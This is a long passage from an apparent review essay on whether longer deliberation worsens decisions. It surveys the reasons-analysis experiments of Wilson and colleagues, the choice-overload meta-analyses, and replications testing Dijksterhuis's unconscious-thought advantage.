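On this account, analyzing reasons works differently from rating every attribute, which flattens people's preferences. If analyzing reasons did the same, the women who wrote reasons would have given the five posters more similar scores. Wilson and colleagues compared the gap between each woman's highest and lowest ratings and found no significant difference between the groups. The women who wrote reasons preferred different posters, but about as strongly as the others did.

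One result fits the explanation less well. Women who wrote reasons but still took home a painting probably chose what they would have chosen anyway, so they should have had nothing to regret. But these 14 women averaged −0.10 on satisfaction, compared with +0.23 for the control women who took a painting. Of the women who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster, the six who could be reached were the least satisfied, at −0.45, as the theory implies. The groups are tiny and the women sorted themselves into them by choosing, so the differences may mean little. It remains possible that writing reasons lowers satisfaction in some way unrelated to picking the wrong poster.

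The explanation also implies that giving reasons is sometimes harmless. Wilson and colleagues point out that there are only a few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and these are probably the real ones, so giving them should do no harm. Even false reasons are harmless if they support the original feeling. Someone who loves a painting for its composition but wrongly credits its colours will go on loving it.

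Wilson and colleagues also suggest that when the original feeling is the problem, as with racial prejudice or fear of public speaking, people may do well to weaken it by examining their reasons.

### Whether the choices were really worse

Agreement with experts is a weak standard for taste in jam. The course study uses a somewhat better one, the opinions of other students, which are at least a reasonable guide to whether one will enjoy a course. Later satisfaction is better still, because the person who made the choice reports it. The results agree under all three standards, which is reassuring, and a critic would have to explain each result separately.

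Later satisfaction is also an imperfect test of the women's choices. Wilson and colleagues interpret the women's regret as a return to their real preferences, but it could also be a return to their old habits. A woman who had learned to look at posters in a new way, and kept doing so, might have been happy with the cat poster. The study shows that the new preferences did not last, which makes them a poor guide to a choice that has to last, but it is harder to say whether they were mistaken.

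The samples were also small. The share of women who took a painting differed by 32 percentage points (95% versus 64%), but with about 20 women in each group, a rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere from 10 to 54 points. For satisfaction, the reported statistics give an effect size of about 0.7, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.4. The true harm could therefore be very large or hardly noticeable. Small studies with significant results also tend to exaggerate effects, because they usually reach significance only when the observed difference happens to be large.

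Newell and Shanks also suggest that students in the jam study who had just written that they liked a jam's fruitiness may have rated it highly to look consistent, in case someone checked. This is less likely in the poster study, because the experimenter told the women that she wouldn't need their written reasons, threw the sheets away before they rated the posters, and let them put their ratings in a covered box. The women may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes.

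The second doubt is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have forgotten or confused the flavours. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more than those who wrote later. Five people are too few to settle the question, but if the delay explains the difference, forgetting caused part of the harm. Someone who thinks with the jam still in front of her might do better.

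### A different kind of thinking, or just more of it

The women who wrote reasons spent more time thinking about the posters than the control group, who spent those minutes answering questions about their degrees. They also had to explain their reactions. To separate the effect of extra thinking time from the effect of explaining, an experiment would need a third group that thought about the posters for just as long without explaining anything.

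Other studies suggest that the kind of thinking matters most. Wilson and colleagues cite two experiments from 1986 in which people concentrated on *how* they felt about something, without asking why. This did not disrupt their attitudes the way analyzing reasons did, and focusing on a feeling can strengthen it, much as in Tesser's result. The dissertation *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005) likewise concludes from the earlier research that mere thought should make attitudes more extreme, while analyzing reasons should make them less so. If the length of thinking were the main cause, the two instructions shouldn't have opposite effects.

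Wilson and Kraft had people analyze the reasons for their feelings about a dating relationship on four separate occasions. Attitudes changed about as much as they did after a single session, so the three additional sessions neither added to any harm from the first nor undid it. Wilson and colleagues still thought that a longer and deeper analysis might have a different effect, since people in their experiments usually introspected only briefly.

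These experiments show that a few minutes of one kind of deliberation, listing reasons, can make some choices worse. Many people who think for longer probably start listing reasons without being told to, particularly if they expect to have to justify the choice to someone else, but none of the jam, course or poster studies measured how often this happens.

### Whether knowledge protects people

In 1989 Wilson, Kraft and Dunn asked people to analyze the reasons for their political attitudes. Afterwards, people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes, while people who knew a lot did not. This is probably because well-informed people have consistent beliefs, so any belief that comes to mind supports the attitude they already hold. People with less consistent beliefs may happen to think of one that conflicts with their attitude.

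Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the poster study by counting the art courses each woman had taken. Among women with few courses, those who wrote reasons rated the paintings 5.6 on average, against 7.4 in the control group. Among women with more courses, there was almost no difference (6.5 for those who wrote reasons and 6.3 for the control group). Satisfaction was also lower among those who wrote reasons, by 0.75 units in the less experienced group and 0.16 units in the more experienced group.

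The evidence is suggestive at best. The experimenters knew the art-course history of only 35 women, in four groups, and the standard test of whether the effect of thinking about reasons depended on knowledge was not significant (p = 0.14; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven). A more targeted test was significant, but the researchers had designed it to detect the exact pattern they expected.

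It is also unclear how much this kind of protection helps. The well-informed people in the 1989 study were protected in the sense that their attitudes didn't change. A lifelong partisan who knows hundreds of facts, nearly all on one side, would have equally stable attitudes. Tesser's work suggests that thinking may even make such a person more extreme, because everything she brings to mind agrees with what she already feels. In Yudkowsky's proposal, people would both know more and think for longer, and these studies can't show whether the added knowledge would correct their attitudes or only make them harder to change.

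### Later tests

Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked people to predict the winners of college basketball games, a task that has right answers, unlike judgments of taste. Those who analyzed their reasons predicted less accurately than those who went with their gut. The result extends the harm from analyzing reasons beyond preferences to factual predictions, a distinction that Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) use to organize the research in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*. The researchers told both groups in the basketball study how to think, so the difference might come partly from the advantage of trusting one's gut.

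Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, re-examined the course study with a modified procedure and found that people who introspected remembered the important information less well. They also argued that researchers should stop treating introspection as one thing, since different forms of it may affect judgment differently.

Thorsteinson and Withrow ran the most direct independent test of giving reasons, though they were mainly interested in the claim that distraction improves complex choices. They showed 153 students 15 written facts about each of four apartments, for four seconds per fact. The best apartment had nine good features and three bad ones, and the worst had three good and nine bad. Some students rated the apartments immediately. Others first spent four minutes either thinking about them, listing reasons for and against them, or doing an unrelated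 memory task.

All four groups gave similar ratings. On a scale from 1 to 9, the best apartment averaged 7.0 and the worst 4.5, and the small differences between groups were well within chance. Writing reasons also didn't make students dwell on irrelevant details. Of the facts they later recalled, 16% were neutral ones that didn't help tell the apartments apart, compared with 22% among students who had answered immediately. Four minutes of ordinary thinking made no difference either, so the extra time seems to have neither helped nor harmed judgments on this task.

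A null result from 153 people doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 38 students in each group, comparing two groups could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.65 or more. The poster study found an effect of about that size, but one half as large would probably have gone unnoticed. Thorsteinson and Withrow also offer a good explanation for why they might have found no effect even if Wilson is right. Their students only read about the apartments, so the facts that were easy to state were the same ones that had shaped their opinions. Someone who visits an apartment may like it for its light or quiet but talk about the rent when asked why.

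This account also fits Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning puzzles, on which writing explanations helped slightly. The answer to the bat-and-ball problem depends entirely on steps that one can write down, so explaining them can only bring the right considerations to mind. The basketball study fits less well, since many facts that help predict a game, such as a team's record, are easy to put into words.

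The jam study's reputation now exceeds its evidence. Newell and Shanks say that its conclusions have "gained folkloric status". In a teaching video about the study, New York University psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel tell students that "in most cases, people have no idea why they feel the way they do". Wilson and Schooler had concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Even that cautious claim rests on experiments with a few dozen people per group, run when psychologists rarely preregistered their studies. A convincing replication would need hundreds of people per group, options that they can taste or see for themselves, and one group that thinks for the same length of time without giving reasons.

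## More options to weigh: the choice overload dispute since 2000

People who think about a decision for longer often find more options. A student looking for a summer job might come up with three possibilities in the first minute and a dozen by the end of the week. If people choose worse when they have too many options, longer deliberation could do harm just by adding options. Psychologists use the term choice overload for the claim that more options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. Their experiments vary the number of options but not the thinking time, so they test only one step in this argument.

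The claim conflicts with standard economic models, in which an ideal reasoner can ignore an extra option, so a longer menu can't leave her worse off. Good's theorem favors free evidence for much the same reason. Choice also has well-documented benefits for ordinary people, and *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, by Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, lists better performance and more motivation among them.

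### Jams, chocolates and essay topics

The best-known experiments come from *When Choice Is Demotivating*, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000). Researchers have cited it more than 6,000 times, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. In one experiment, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, with either 6 or 24 exotic jams on display. They gave every visitor to the table a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The large display attracted about 60% of passersby and the small one about 40%. But only 3% of visitors to the large display bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30% of visitors to the small one.

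The large display may have attracted more people who were only curious, which would lower the percentage of its visitors who bought jam. But that can't explain the whole gap, because about 12% of everyone who walked past bought jam when the table held 6 (30% of the 40% who stopped), compared with about 2% when it held 24.

In another experiment, people picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 6.3 for those with 6. Participants could then take their payment as money or as a box of chocolates, and 12% of the people with 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48% of the people with 6. The two groups together had only 67 people.

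Iyengar and Lepper also offered students extra credit for an optional essay, with a choice of either 6 or 30 topics. Of those with 6 topics, 74% wrote the essay, compared with 60% of those with 30, and the essays from the first group were somewhat better. This was the only one of the three experiments in which someone other than the chooser judged the result. The marks are still an imperfect measure of how well students chose, because a student can pick a good topic and write badly about it.

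### An average close to zero

Other researchers soon found similar effects with pens, coffee and gift boxes, but some attempts to repeat the original experiments did not find the effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found almost no effect (an effect size of 0.02). Attempts with exotic chocolates and jelly beans also found no overload.

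*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The experiments typically compared about 7 options with about 34. A positive effect meant that the larger set made people less satisfied or less likely to choose, and a negative effect meant the opposite. The average effect was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.12.

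Publication bias probably contributed to choice overload's reputation. Scheibehenne and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 13 journal articles and 16 unpublished manuscripts, and estimated that the effect size for overload was about 0.27 higher in published experiments. Newer experiments also showed less overload than older ones.

The number of options can still matter in particular situations, even though the average effect is near zero. The experiments differed much more than chance would predict, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly 30% of the situations that researchers studied produced overload of at least 0.2, and roughly 26% produced a benefit at least that large. These shares depend heavily on a few extreme results. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest effects, the average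 stayed at zero and most of the unexplained spread disappeared.

### The four conditions

Five years later, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 observations from 7,202 people and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It found four conditions that make overload more or less likely, and the overall effect was significant after accounting for them.

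Preference uncertainty is how unsure people are of what they want. Alexander Chernev had already tested this in three experiments in 2003, mostly with chocolates. People with no clear idea of what they wanted suffered from the larger set (effects of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.47), while people with a clear idea benefited from it (−0.36, −0.33 and −0.28). Feeling knowledgeable about a product is different from knowing what one wants. The BehavioralEconomics.com glossary entry *Choice overload* describes work by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that sellers should offer more options where people feel ignorant, as with wine, and fewer where they feel well informed, as with soft drinks.

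Decision task difficulty covers the circumstances of the choice, such as a time limit. Inbar and colleagues let people pick from 6 or 30 chocolates and found strong overload among people who felt rushed (effect size 1.21) and almost none among the others (0.08). Each of these two comparisons had about 21 people, so even a difference this large is uncertain. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found overload in an experiment where people choosing a charity expected to have to justify their choice.

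Choice set complexity concerns the options themselves. One excellent apartment among 20 poor ones is an easy choice. It is much harder to choose among 20 good apartments that each have a different advantage, such as a garden or a short commute.

The last condition is the decision goal, with overload more likely when people mainly want to decide with little effort. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, distinguish between shopping to buy and merely browsing, since browsers feel less pressure. The evidence for this condition is weaker because nearly all the relevant experiments asked people whether they would prefer a large or a small assortment. Zhang and Xu excluded these experiments from their analysis because such a preference doesn't show how much better or worse off people are with each assortment. That left only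 two effects relating to the decision goal.

### How both meta-analyses can be right

Chernev's 2003 experiments show how the two results fit together. His six effects have a small average, 0.13, although the number of options mattered in every case. Such an average depends on how many experiments used people with clear preferences and how many used people without. If researchers had recruited more wine experts, the average would have been lower, without any change in how people choose.

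Like Chernev and colleagues, Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with expertise or clear preferences do better with more options. The two teams disagree about whether the known conditions are enough to predict when overload will occur. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify any set of conditions that reliably produces it.

Later reanalyses did not settle the matter. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) corrected for publication bias by studying only the significant results, and found a general lack of support for choice overload. McShane and Böckenholt (2018) used the same data as Chernev and colleagues and found strong evidence for it, but thought there were probably other conditions that nobody had identified.

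Zhang and Xu tried a different approach. If overload exists, satisfaction must rise with the number of options at first and then fall, since people prefer two options to no choice. The conditions could then make the curve steeper or flatter, or they could move its peak, so that, for example, a novice does best with 10 options and an expert with 20. A single experiment that compares two set sizes can't distinguish these possibilities, but many experiments with different set sizes can.

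The invented figures below show why. Each cell gives the change in satisfaction for two groups of people when an experimenter adds six options.

| How options affect the two groups | From 2 to 8 options | From 12 to 18 | From 24 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group always gains, the other always loses | +0.6 and −0.6 | +0.6 and −0.6 | +0.6 and −0.6 |
| Both peak at 15 options, one more sharply | +0.6 and +1.2 | 0 and 0 | −0.6 and −1.2 |
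| One peaks at 10 options, the other at 20 | +0.6 and +0.6 | −0.6 and +0.6 | −0.6 and −0.6 |

The last row is the only one in which the groups disagree most in the middle. So if the peak moves, published results should vary most when the two set sizes are near the typical peak, and less when both sizes are very small or very large. Zhang and Xu tested this on the data from Chernev and colleagues. The results varied most when the midpoint between the two set sizes was 10 to 12 options, and much less at midpoints of 5 or 19. They conclude that choice overload is real, and that the number of options at which it begins depends on the person and the task.

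This explains the conflict well, since a real effect whose peak moves can average out to almost nothing. But the evidence is indirect, and a few studies may account for much of it. The highest figure for variation, at a midpoint of 12, falls by almost half when Zhang and Xu group the studies slightly more broadly, though they report that the pattern held when they left out one study at a time. None of the studies of task difficulty had a midpoint between 6.5 and 16, so the data can't show whether a time limit moves the peak or only makes the curve steeper.

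### A test on 1.6 million shoppers

Larger experiments make it possible to look for the peak directly. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba over two months in 2020. When a customer asked a seller about a product but did not buy anything within five minutes, Alibaba sent a follow-up message. The researchers varied whether the message showed only that product or also one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people saw it.

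People were most likely to buy when the message showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. The drop was larger for expensive items and during the working week, and smaller for clothing. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so many shoppers, and the purchases were real, made by people who were free to buy nothing.

But the experiment provides little evidence about whether people judge worse when they consider more options. Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64% of the fall in purchases to people who never clicked on a product. Those shoppers thought less about the options. And someone who already owns two phone chargers may well be right not to buy another.

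The peak was also far lower than in other experiments. Zhang and Xu reanalyzed an experiment by Moser and colleagues (2017), in which 611 people chose from 12 to 72 chocolates on a shopping page. Satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50 options. How many options are too many therefore depends on who is choosing and what they are choosing.

### Job seekers who did better and felt worse

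Most of these experiments had stakes of only a few dollars. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) studied a much more important decision, the choice of a job. They asked students in the autumn of their final year how hard they try to find the best option rather than one that is good enough, then followed them through their job search. Psychologists call people who seek the best option maximizers and people who settle for a good enough one satisficers.

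The maximizers found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher than the satisficers' jobs. But they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse throughout the search, seemingly in part because they kept thinking about other jobs, including ones they never had a chance of getting.

The maximizers earned more but were less satisfied, and neither measure is obviously the right one for judging their choices. Salary leaves out most of what makes a job good, and the maximizers may have given up interesting work or a pleasant city for higher pay. But their dissatisfaction may also come more from their temperament than from their jobs, since a person who always wants the best will find fault with almost anything. If so, they would have been even less happy with the satisficers' jobs.

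The study also can't show that searching harder caused either result, because the researchers did not assign people to be maximizers. Ambitious students may search harder and also earn more for other reasons. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt the role of options in particular. Scheibehenne and colleagues found four studies that tested whether larger sets of options hurt maximizers more than other people, and none could establish this.

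### From options on a shelf to considerations in a mind

Much of what people find when they think for longer is more like new features of an option than new options. Someone deciding whether to accept a job thinks of the commute, the pension and what her sister would say. There is some evidence that the number of features matters. Greifeneder and colleagues (2010) had people choose from 6 or 30 pencils. The larger set made people less satisfied when the researchers described each pencil by six features (0.81), but not when they described it by one (−0.12). The results for music players were similar, with overload at nine features (0.54) and none at four (−0.28). Long deliberation could add both options and features, the combination that lowered satisfaction in these experiments. Harm from added features would also fit Wilson and Schooler's finding that students chose courses less well after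 rating every piece of information about them.

Other evidence suggests that the harm would be smaller for someone who is only thinking. In experiments by Inbar and colleagues, overload was strongest among people who felt rushed, and a person who deliberates for longer has more time for each option. Shoppers also face 24 jams at once, whereas a thinker usually comes up with possibilities one at a time and can drop the bad ones along the way. People have many such shortcuts, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Jacoby, who first proposed the related idea of information overload, concluded in 1984 that in most real situations people stop far short of overloading themselves. Someone who has to consider every option and every argument can't protect herself this way.

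Much of the measured effect also has no clear counterpart in longer thought. A shopper who walks past the jam or ignores a message avoids the decision altogether, but someone who has been thinking about a question for an hour has already started deciding. The difficulty of settling on an answer and regret about the alternatives could carry over to longer thought. Both could make people less happy with their choices without making the choices worse, as may have happened to the job seekers.

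The average effect of 0.02 therefore gives little reason to expect that people who think for longer will generally choose worse because they have found more options. The risk is greater when people have no settled preference, find the options hard to compare and expect to have to justify their answer, as is often the case with difficult questions about values. The shopping experiments make it plausible that a longer list of considerations would leave people less satisfied or less willing to decide on such questions, but they provide almost no evidence that the answers would be worse.

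## Distraction instead of thought: the unconscious-thought claim since 2004

In 2004 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, of the University of Amsterdam, reported that people who had read a long list of facts about four apartments judged them better after a few minutes of an unrelated task than after a few minutes of thinking about the apartments. He concluded that people keep thinking unconsciously while they attend to something else, and that unconscious thought works better than deliberation for complicated choices. Journalists soon advised readers to sleep on big decisions.

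Psychologists call the claimed benefit of distraction the unconscious-thought advantage. Even if this advantage exists, deliberation may not have negative returns, because people who deliberate could do worse than distracted people and still do better than people who answer at once. Detecting negative returns requires a group that chooses immediately, or groups that deliberate for different lengths of time. Several experiments on unconscious thought included such groups, usually as a side issue.

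### Apartments, cars and puzzles

Most of these experiments follow the method that Dijksterhuis used in 2004. *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, by Dijksterhuis and Nordgren, describes his first experiment. Participants read 48 facts about four imaginary apartments in Amsterdam, twelve for each, in random order. A fact might be that an apartment was in a nice area or that its landlord was very unfriendly. One apartment had mostly good features, one had mostly bad features, and two were in between. Some participants then rated the apartments immediately, some first thought about them for three minutes, and the rest first spent three minutes on a memory task hard enough to keep them from thinking about the apartments. Dijksterhuis compared how much higher each group rated the best apartment than the worst. On average, only the distracted group clearly preferred the best one.

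In his next experiment, participants chose one apartment instead of rating all four. The distracted group picked the best one 59% of the time, the deliberators 47%, and the people who chose at once 36%. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Dijksterhuis also asked whether people had relied on an overall impression or on one or two features. In the distracted group, 56% reported an overall impression, compared with 27% of the deliberators.

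The best-known result came from a 2006 paper in *Science* by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who asked people to choose among four fictional cars. The best car had nine good features out of twelve, two had about six, and the worst had three. After reading the facts, 20 people thought about the cars for four minutes and 20 others solved anagrams. Of those who solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, which is no better than guessing.

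A gap of 35 percentage points is very large, but here it is the difference between 12 people and 5. The earlier evidence was weaker still. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren call the distracted group's advantage over the deliberators in the first apartment experiment significant, but the original test fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the second experiment the gap was 59% against 47%, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in three.

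### The argument from capacity

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define conscious thought as thinking about something while attending to it, and unconscious thought as thinking about it while attending to something else. Someone who can't choose between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday might stop considering the choice, then find a day later that she has settled on Tuscany. On their account, she kept thinking about it unconsciously.

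Dijksterhuis and Nordgren give two main reasons why unconscious thought could produce better choices. The first is that it has more capacity. Old estimates put conscious processing at 10 to 60 bits per second and processing by the whole human system at about 11 million. On their account, a person who deliberates can therefore consider only a few features at a time and must ignore the rest, while unconscious thought can use all of them. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren took this idea from Wilson and Schooler's jam and course studies.

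The figures give little support to this step of the argument. About 10 million of the 11 million bits belong to the visual system, and processing a scene quickly doesn't imply an ability to weigh a garden against a longer commute. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren concede that nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and point out that the gap would remain enormous even if the larger number were ten times too high. But their argument requires a gap between deliberation and the unconscious weighing of options, which these estimates don't measure.

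Their other reason is that expectations tend to guide deliberation. In experiments by Dijksterhuis and Bos, participants learned that they would read about a Moroccan man, then read descriptions of his behaviour, only some of which fitted the stereotype. Participants who then deliberated about him judged him more stereotypically than distracted participants did, and remembered more of the behaviour that fitted. This resembles Tesser's finding that thinking about a first impression tends to strengthen it. This tendency would be a good reason to distrust long deliberation even if unconscious thought had no effect.

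### Whether the puzzle helped or the four minutes hurt

The 2006 result could mean either that the puzzle improved people's choices or that four minutes of compulsory deliberation made them worse. The cars experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that chose immediately.

Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated the experiment with nearly a hundred Australian students and included a group that answered at once. The students rated each car from 1 to 10. Those who deliberated for four minutes rated the best car 2.6 points above the worst, compared with 2.0 points for those who answered at once and 1.2 points for those who did a word-search puzzle. The differences between groups were inconclusive, but they ran in the opposite direction to those in the original experiment.

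Acker then combined his results with those of 16 other experiments, covering 888 people in total. The average effect was 0.25 in favour of distraction, with a plausible range from about −0.02 to 0.52. Only five experiments had significant results. All five favoured distraction, and they had the largest effects and the smallest samples. Nearly all the contrary evidence was still unpublished in 2008.

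He also compared deliberation with immediate choice in 13 data sets. Deliberators did better by only 0.08, with a plausible range that included zero and went no higher than 0.24. A few minutes of thought therefore seemed to add little or nothing to what people already knew when they finished reading.

Payne, Samper, Bettman and Luce at Duke University suspected that making people think for a fixed time was hurting their choices. In *Boundary Conditions on Unconscious Thought in Complex Decision Making* (2008), they had people choose among four lotteries. Some had to think for a long fixed period, some could stop when they liked, and some did an unrelated task. When the payoffs were close together, people who set their own pace did about as well as distracted people, and both did better than those held to the fixed period. When the payoffs differed a lot, people who set their own pace did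 best, and those held to the fixed period again did badly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Conscious vs. Unconscious Thought in Making Complicated Decisions*, the researchers' explanation was that these people had "too much time to think" and moved on to less relevant information.

People who could stop when they liked took an average of 49 seconds in one experiment and 33.5 in the other. If Payne and colleagues are right, returns to deliberation on these lotteries were negative somewhere between half a minute and several minutes. Dijksterhuis and colleagues replied in 2010 that unconscious thought does not work with numbers. That could explain why distracted people did worse than self-paced ones when the payoffs differed a lot, but distracted people had done well with the other set of lotteries, which also involved numbers.

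### When the best car may not be the best

Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?*, reran the cars experiment on 96 French students. They added a group that chose immediately, and they gave the deliberators all 48 facts on paper so that poor memory could not explain bad choices. Of those who chose immediately, 80% picked the best car, compared with 63% of those who solved anagrams for four minutes and 50% of those who deliberated for four minutes.

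The difference between distraction and immediate choice could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign that the puzzle helped. The drop from 80% to 50% is harder to dismiss as chance. It looks like strong evidence of negative returns, since the deliberators had four more minutes and could see every fact.

Rey and colleagues offer a different interpretation. "Best" in these experiments means having the most good features, with cup holders counting as much as fuel economy. Rey and colleagues asked 18 other students to rate, from 0 to 20, how much each feature would influence their choice of a car. Fuel economy averaged 18.3 and cup holders 1.6. They scored each car by adding the ratings of its good features, subtracting the ratings of the others, and dividing by the number of features considered. The table applies this method to the best car, which had nine good features, and the runner-up,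 which had seven.

| Number of features considered, most important first | Score of best car | Score of runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Someone who considers only the three most important features will see a clear winner, but someone who considers the top eight will think the runner-up is slightly better. The students' choices fit this pattern. The runner-up was chosen by 39% of the deliberators and 17% of those who answered at once, and no deliberator chose the worst car. On this account, extra thought made the two leading cars look similar, and many deliberators then chose the runner-up, which researchers count as a mistake.

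Rey and colleagues' account is only partly convincing. It can explain why deliberators might hesitate between the two cars, but it doesn't show that those who chose the runner-up were right, since a student who considered all twelve features would still rate the best car higher. They also devised the account after seeing the results. Still, it raises a fair concern about the whole literature, because the researchers decided in advance which option was best by counting features, and someone with unusual tastes could deliberate perfectly and be scored as wrong.

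### The search for the right conditions

Supporters of the theory also had new results. *The Impact of the Mode of Thought in Complex Decisions* (Usher, Russo and colleagues, 2011) replicated the advantage of distraction in the first of its four experiments. In the same year, Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues pooled a large collection of published and unpublished data and found an average effect of 0.218 in favour of distraction (plausible range 0.13 to 0.31). They concluded that the advantage is real but depends on the details of the experiment.

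They found that distraction had a larger advantage when the choice was complex, when people expected to judge the options later and tried to form a general impression of them, when the facts about each option were shown together and with pictures, and when each fact appeared briefly. Word-search puzzles worked better as a distraction than anagrams, and short periods of distraction or deliberation worked better than long ones.

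Some of these conditions, especially complexity, follow from the theory, but others don't. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe unconscious thought as slow, so it is odd that less time for it would produce a larger benefit. Comparing dozens of small experiments on many features will also link some features to larger effects by chance, so the list needed a test on new data.

Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, tried to find the effect by following the list. They first counted 55 published experiments on judgments and choices, of which 25 favoured distraction, 26 showed no significant difference and four favoured deliberation.

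They also examined the 26 experiments that used four options with twelve features each. Seven of these showed a significant advantage for distraction, and in six of the seven the deliberators did no better than guessing. Deliberators did that badly in only one of the other 19 experiments. Perhaps something in those laboratories made deliberation fail, but luck would produce the same pattern, because with 20 people per group, a significant gap usually requires one group to do much worse than it normally would.

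Nieuwenstein and van Rijn tried to reproduce such failures. In their first experiment, 48 students each made one choice after three minutes of deliberation and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They chose the best option 52% of the time after deliberating and 63% of the time after the puzzles, not a significant difference. The researchers also scored each option by how much each feature mattered to that student, and again found no significant difference. This partly addresses the concern that researchers count the wrong option as best in these experiments.

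When a new group of 24 people was tired out with 45 minutes of other tasks, the conditions again did not differ, with 42% correct in each. In the last experiment, 24 people chose among five options with 15 features each, which should have favoured unconscious thought if it has more capacity than conscious thought. After distraction, 21% picked the best option, about what guessing would give, compared with 46% after deliberation. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

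### A test on 399 students

All of these experiments were small, so Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues ran a much larger one at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had done his early work (*On making the right choice*, 2015). The experiment met the conditions that Strick and colleagues had identified. The 399 first-year psychology students saw twelve facts about each of four cars or apartments, grouped by option and shown with a picture for two and a half seconds each. Each student made one choice after deliberating and one after three minutes of word-search puzzles, in random order. Half the students had to deliberate for three minutes, and the other half could stop when they liked.

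The students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after distraction, a difference well within chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% after deliberation and 55.2% after distraction.

The Bayes factor of 7.83, calculated from these first choices, means that the results were nearly eight times as probable if distraction has no advantage as if it has the kind of advantage its supporters had reported. Nieuwenstein and colleagues based that alternative on six experiments by supporters, in which 62% of distracted people and only 31% of deliberators chose correctly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large advantage but weaker evidence against a small one. A rough calculation from Nieuwenstein and colleagues' figures gives a range of about −0.2 to 0.2 for the true effect, which only just excludes the average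 of 0.218 that Strick and colleagues had estimated.

The table shows how often people chose the best option in the main experiments. The second column gives the number of people who deliberated.

| Experiment | Deliberators | At once | After deliberation | After distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijksterhuis, 2004, apartments | 30 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 2006, cars | 20 | not tested | 25% | 60% |
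| Rey and colleagues, cars | 36 | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, first experiment | 48 | not tested | 52% | 63% |
| Nieuwenstein and colleagues | 399 | not tested | 58% | 62% |

Distraction beats deliberation in every row, but the gap shrinks as the number of people grows. The results after distraction stay at about 60%, while the results after deliberation range from 25% to 58%.

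Nieuwenstein and colleagues then pooled the earlier experiments on complex choices with their own, which gave 61 effects. Only 16 were significant, 12 favouring distraction and four favouring deliberation. The average effect was 0.15 in favour of distraction, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.26, which taken at face value is a small but real advantage. But the significant results favouring distraction came only from the less precise experiments, and few equally imprecise experiments found large effects the other way. If publication bias kept more of these out of the literature, the average is too high.

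The researchers corrected for this with a standard method called trim and fill. It assumes that experiments of a given precision should scatter evenly around the true average, and it adds imaginary results where some seem to be missing. It added ten, and the average fell to 0.018, with a range from −0.10 to 0.14.

This correction is a guess, since nobody knows whether ten such unpublished experiments exist. Small experiments can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as being run more carefully. But the large experiment's result, which needed no correction, agrees with the corrected average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also explain why contrary results might have gone unpublished. A benefit from distraction is surprising, and surprising results are easier to publish. Researchers who repeated the original small design and found the opposite could expect reviewers to object to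 the small sample.

### Twenty-three seconds or three minutes

Dijksterhuis and colleagues had a weak basis for choosing a long deliberation period. Most people they asked in earlier tests said that three or four minutes was enough, but that doesn't show they needed that long. In the 399-student experiment, students who could stop when they liked took an average of 23 seconds.

They chose the best option 56.9% of the time. Students who had to wait the full three minutes had almost eight times as much assigned time and chose it 59.4% of the time. The difference is not significant. A rough calculation puts the true effect of the longer period between a loss of 7 percentage points and a gain of 12, so the extra time can't have done nearly as much harm as in the 2006 experiment.

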